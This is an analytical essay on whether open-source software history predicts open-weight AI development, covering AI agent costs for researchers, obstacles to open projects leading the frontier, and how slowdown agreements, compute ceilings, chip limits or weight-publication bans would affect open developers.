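Volunteers gave software projects skilled labour that companies would have had to pay for. This advantage is shrinking because laboratories can now buy computing that does some of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI agents a day, and a tenth of researchers used over $7,000. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

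At $2,400 a day, one researcher's agents would cost $600,000 over 250 working days. A team of 30, the number of core contributors to Olmo 3, would spend $18 million a year, more than six times the estimated cost of training and testing the largest Olmo 3 model. OpenAI pays less than list price because it owns the models, while an open project has to rent them or run its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, so using it might cut the bill to around $9 million if it needed no more tokens for the same work.

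Agents still can't replace most of what a good researcher does. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for serving models. Agents can help a small open team do work that once required a large one, but a richer laboratory can run far more of them and gets new models months before anybody else. Benkler expected peer production to do best where equipment is cheap and human creativity is scarce. If agents keep improving, computing power becomes scarcer relative to labour, which favours whoever owns the most chips.

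### What weakens the precedent most

These differences matter much more for an open project trying to lead than for one trying to follow. The ranking below is a judgment of how much each difference weakens open-source software as a precedent for leading, starting with the one that weakens it most.

| | Difference from software | Weakens the precedent for following? | Weakens it for leading? |
|---|---|---|---|
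| 1 | Finding new methods takes very expensive experiments | Slightly, since followers can reuse what leaders found | Greatly |
| 2 | Every new model needs another large payment | Greatly at three months, hardly at all at two years | Greatly |
| 3 | Testing outside contributions costs money | Somewhat | Greatly |
| 4 | AI agents replace free labour with a computing bill | Slightly | Somewhat, and increasingly |
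| 5 | Most developers withhold their data and training code | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| 6 | Running a finished model is expensive | Hardly | Hardly, though it slows adoption |

The cost of experiments is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the final run, because a single donor or government can pay for one large run, as Marin's donor did. Leading the frontier requires years of failed experiments, with no guarantee that the next model will be better. Linux developers also had to experiment once they had passed Unix, but an engineer could test a new version of read-copy update on a single machine.

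Withheld training data matters less than critics of open-weight models might claim, because it hinders universities and volunteers much more than companies like DeepSeek.

Companies with enough money can overcome all six differences, so the software record is a better guide to what a well-funded company, like Google with Android, could do with a language model than to what volunteers like Linux's early developers could do. Moonshot's progress suggests that a company can stay close without the largest budget, but no open developer has yet had to fund frontier exploration alone.

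### If closed laboratories slow down

Proposals for a slowdown differ in whom they would bind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) suggests three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order, and that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

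The second step alone would leave out Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which are Chinese. If it covered all frontier developers in democratic countries, it could include Nvidia and Amazon, even though they publish weights. The agreement would divide developers by country rather than by openness.

If limits applied only to closed companies, open developers would lose little at first. Existing closed models would probably stay on sale, so anyone could keep learning from them and match them using mostly known methods. At recent lags, the best open-weight developers could catch up to those models within several months. They would then have to pass the models that closed laboratories use internally. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

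After that, open developers would have to find the next improvements themselves. They could probably afford to continue, since Nvidia's reported $26 billion for open models is several times what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. They would most likely advance more slowly than the closed laboratories had, because they have fewer chips and would no longer have newer closed models to learn from. The closed laboratories might also resume development once an open model came close, as Microsoft did when Firefox gained users.

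So far the actual slowdown is small. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the first concrete step by a leading laboratory. According to 机器之心, Anthropic will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If other closed laboratories also delayed by six weeks and open developers kept their speed, a three-month lag would shrink by about half, but open models would still be behind.

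Rules that also limit chips or training runs would slow open developers directly, and perhaps more than closed ones, which already own many chips. Their effect would depend largely on what they count. A ceiling of 10^26 operations per run would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. If efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two to hold ability at the same level.

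The same rate of improvement would also make enforcement harder. After two years, a result that first needed 230,000 home graphics cards would need about 6,400, if the better methods were public. The memory and communication problems would remain, but a cluster of that size would be much easier to hide in a warehouse. One commenter in the discussion that backslashN started similarly concluded that secret projects are easier than some pause proposals assume. Nesov was less worried, because he thinks the most dangerous abilities may still require very large runs.

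Unlike a limit on each run, a limit on the total number of chips would also restrict experiments. This would probably slow algorithmic progress for everyone, leaving open developers with fewer new methods to use.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that laboratories might respond by applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Open developers could do the same with any base model whose weights are public, so a limit on pretraining alone would still let them improve models by the cheaper method.

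A ban on publishing new frontier weights would stop the open frontier even if open developers had plenty of money. Moonshot could continue training models but could only sell access to them, which would make it another closed laboratory. People would keep the weights they had already downloaded and could improve them through reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek improved V3, until the old base models became the main constraint. A ban that also covered training recipes would end the exchange of methods between open developers, while one that covered only weights might leave projects like Marin free to publish everything else. Either version would need China's cooperation, because companies there publish most of the best open-weight models.
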